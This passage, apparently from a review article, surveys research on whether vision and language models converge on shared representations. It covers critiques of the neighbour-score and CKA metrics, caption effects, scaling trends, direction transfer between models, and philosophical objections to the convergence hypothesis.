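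The score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues set k, the number of neighbours, to 1 percent of the collection. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 percent, but 1 percent of 15 million items is 150,000 neighbours. They therefore dispute that the agreement found by Gröger and colleagues is local. They think the neighbour score with 1,024 items reflects the same broad categories as CKA.

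Photographs from 1,000 ImageNet classes, paired with long generated captions, provided further support. Agreement between vision and language models reached 83 to 92 percent of the agreement between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 percent by rank-based RSA. Keeping only the three largest components of each model gave an RSA score of 0.75, and adding the rest lowered it to 0.55. Models of the same kind agreed on the smaller components, so these were not simply noise. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words.

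Other experiments also found mostly coarse agreement:

- *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) grouped inputs into clusters and found much stronger agreement between images and text across the cluster centres than within individual clusters. The first ten principal components accounted for most of the agreement.
- *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) replaced every caption with a similar one from another image. Human judges considered most of the replacements wrong, but CKA and the neighbour score kept most of their margin.

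The second experiment is especially informative because it changes the pairing directly. Shuffling captions at random destroys both broad and specific correspondences, so a score above the shuffled baseline could come from either. Replacing a caption with a similar one removes only the specific correspondence.

*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025), however, found that the semantics shared by vision and language models matched fine differences in human judgements. This suggests that agreement extends beyond object categories, though it is compatible with low neighbour scores in very large collections if people also rely on broad semantic features.

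Koepke and colleagues found another problem with the neighbour score. It fell when they added more captions per image or more images per caption, even when they counted any valid match as correct. One model may have several versions of the same item close together while the other has only one. They regard this as a limitation of the measure, so the drop is not itself evidence that the models disagree.

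### Newer models and better captions

The original trend also predicts that newer language models will agree even more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested this on 55 language models, using the original 1,024 pairs. They fitted a line relating agreement to capability in older models and extended it to newer ones. When they measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than their average would have. The trend partly continued when they measured capability by commonsense questions or text prediction. In smaller tests, it was slight for video and absent for audio.

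The captions may explain part of this. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer vision model, and correlated the neighbour score with accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 on WIT, whose captions are short and noisy, and 0.26 on another set with short captions. On DOCCI, which has long descriptions written by people, it was 0.66 with or without calibration. Shortening the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length still gave a correlation of 0.59, so length alone does not explain the difference.

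The two studies address slightly different questions. The 21 models include both old and new ones, so part of the correlation may come from the gap between generations, while Koepke and colleagues tested only whether the newest models continue the trend. Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 pairs and k = 10, so their results concern the coarse agreement that both sides accept. Scores on a test of mathematical reasoning did not correlate significantly with agreement, although Huh and colleagues had reported a relationship with the same test.

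Herbst and colleagues also found that separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3 on DOCCI and on COCO, another set with captions written by people. This was higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2, which were trained to match images with text, but well below the roughly 0.5 between models of the same kind. A model can therefore be good at matching images with captions without having a high neighbour score.

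Measured similarity also depends on which tokens are averaged. Huh and colleagues averaged over the tokens of the caption. Wang and colleagues, two of whom had also proposed the Platonic hypothesis, more than doubled debiased CKA on WIT by averaging over generated tokens instead.

### Transferring directions between models

A similarity score does not show whether one model could use another's representation. Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each word, they found the direction in a hidden layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then compared the cosine similarities among 1,456 such directions in 23 language models from five families.

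Debiased CKA between models of different families averaged 0.50 in the first layer and 0.78 in late layers, against 0.002 with the words shuffled. Much of this agreement comes from the output weights, which alone gave 0.64. Within families, the score rose with size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off. This is evidence of convergence among small models, but not of steady convergence on a single representation among large ones.

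The researchers then fitted a rotation between two models' representations using some of the words and applied it to others. Between language models, the rotation had 92 percent of the steering effect of the best linear map. They also took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in a language model trained only on text and rotated it into a model that processes both images and text. When they added it to the representation of a photograph of a dog, the second model identified an elephant.

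That model had learned from paired images and text, which could explain the match. But rotations also worked with image classifiers that had never processed text. A word's rotated direction raised the score of the corresponding class above almost all others, including for classes left out of the fit. These experiments intervened on the models, so they show more than a correlation between similarity tables. But they only tested differences between classes of object, so the models may not agree about differences within a class.

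### Convergence on what

Similarity between models' representations does not necessarily come from the world they describe. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.612 after training, but 0.864 between models with random weights. It attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture. A high CKA score is therefore not proof of learning, but the comparison does not establish how much of the 0.612 comes from architecture, because training may have replaced most of the initial similarity with similarity of another kind. Shuffling the inputs cannot separate the effects of architecture and learning either, because it removes both.

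Two philosophical papers question whether agreement between models shows that they are converging on a representation of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models of different kinds share semantic structure but finds it unclear what they are supposed to converge on. Huh and colleagues describe reality as a probability distribution over events. The paper argues that representations cannot converge on a distribution, because a distribution is not itself a representation. They could converge on a representation of the distribution, but the hypothesis would then need a definition of that representation.

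*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies the disjunction problem, an older puzzle about mental content, to the convergence hypothesis. If a mental state responds to horses and also to cows seen at night, its correlations with the world do not determine whether it represents horses or "horses or cows at night". Two models could likewise get a perfect score of 1 on covariance-based measures, including linear CKA, because both respond to the same misleading feature. The paper suggests that testing a stronger version of the hypothesis would require examining how models use their representations in tasks.
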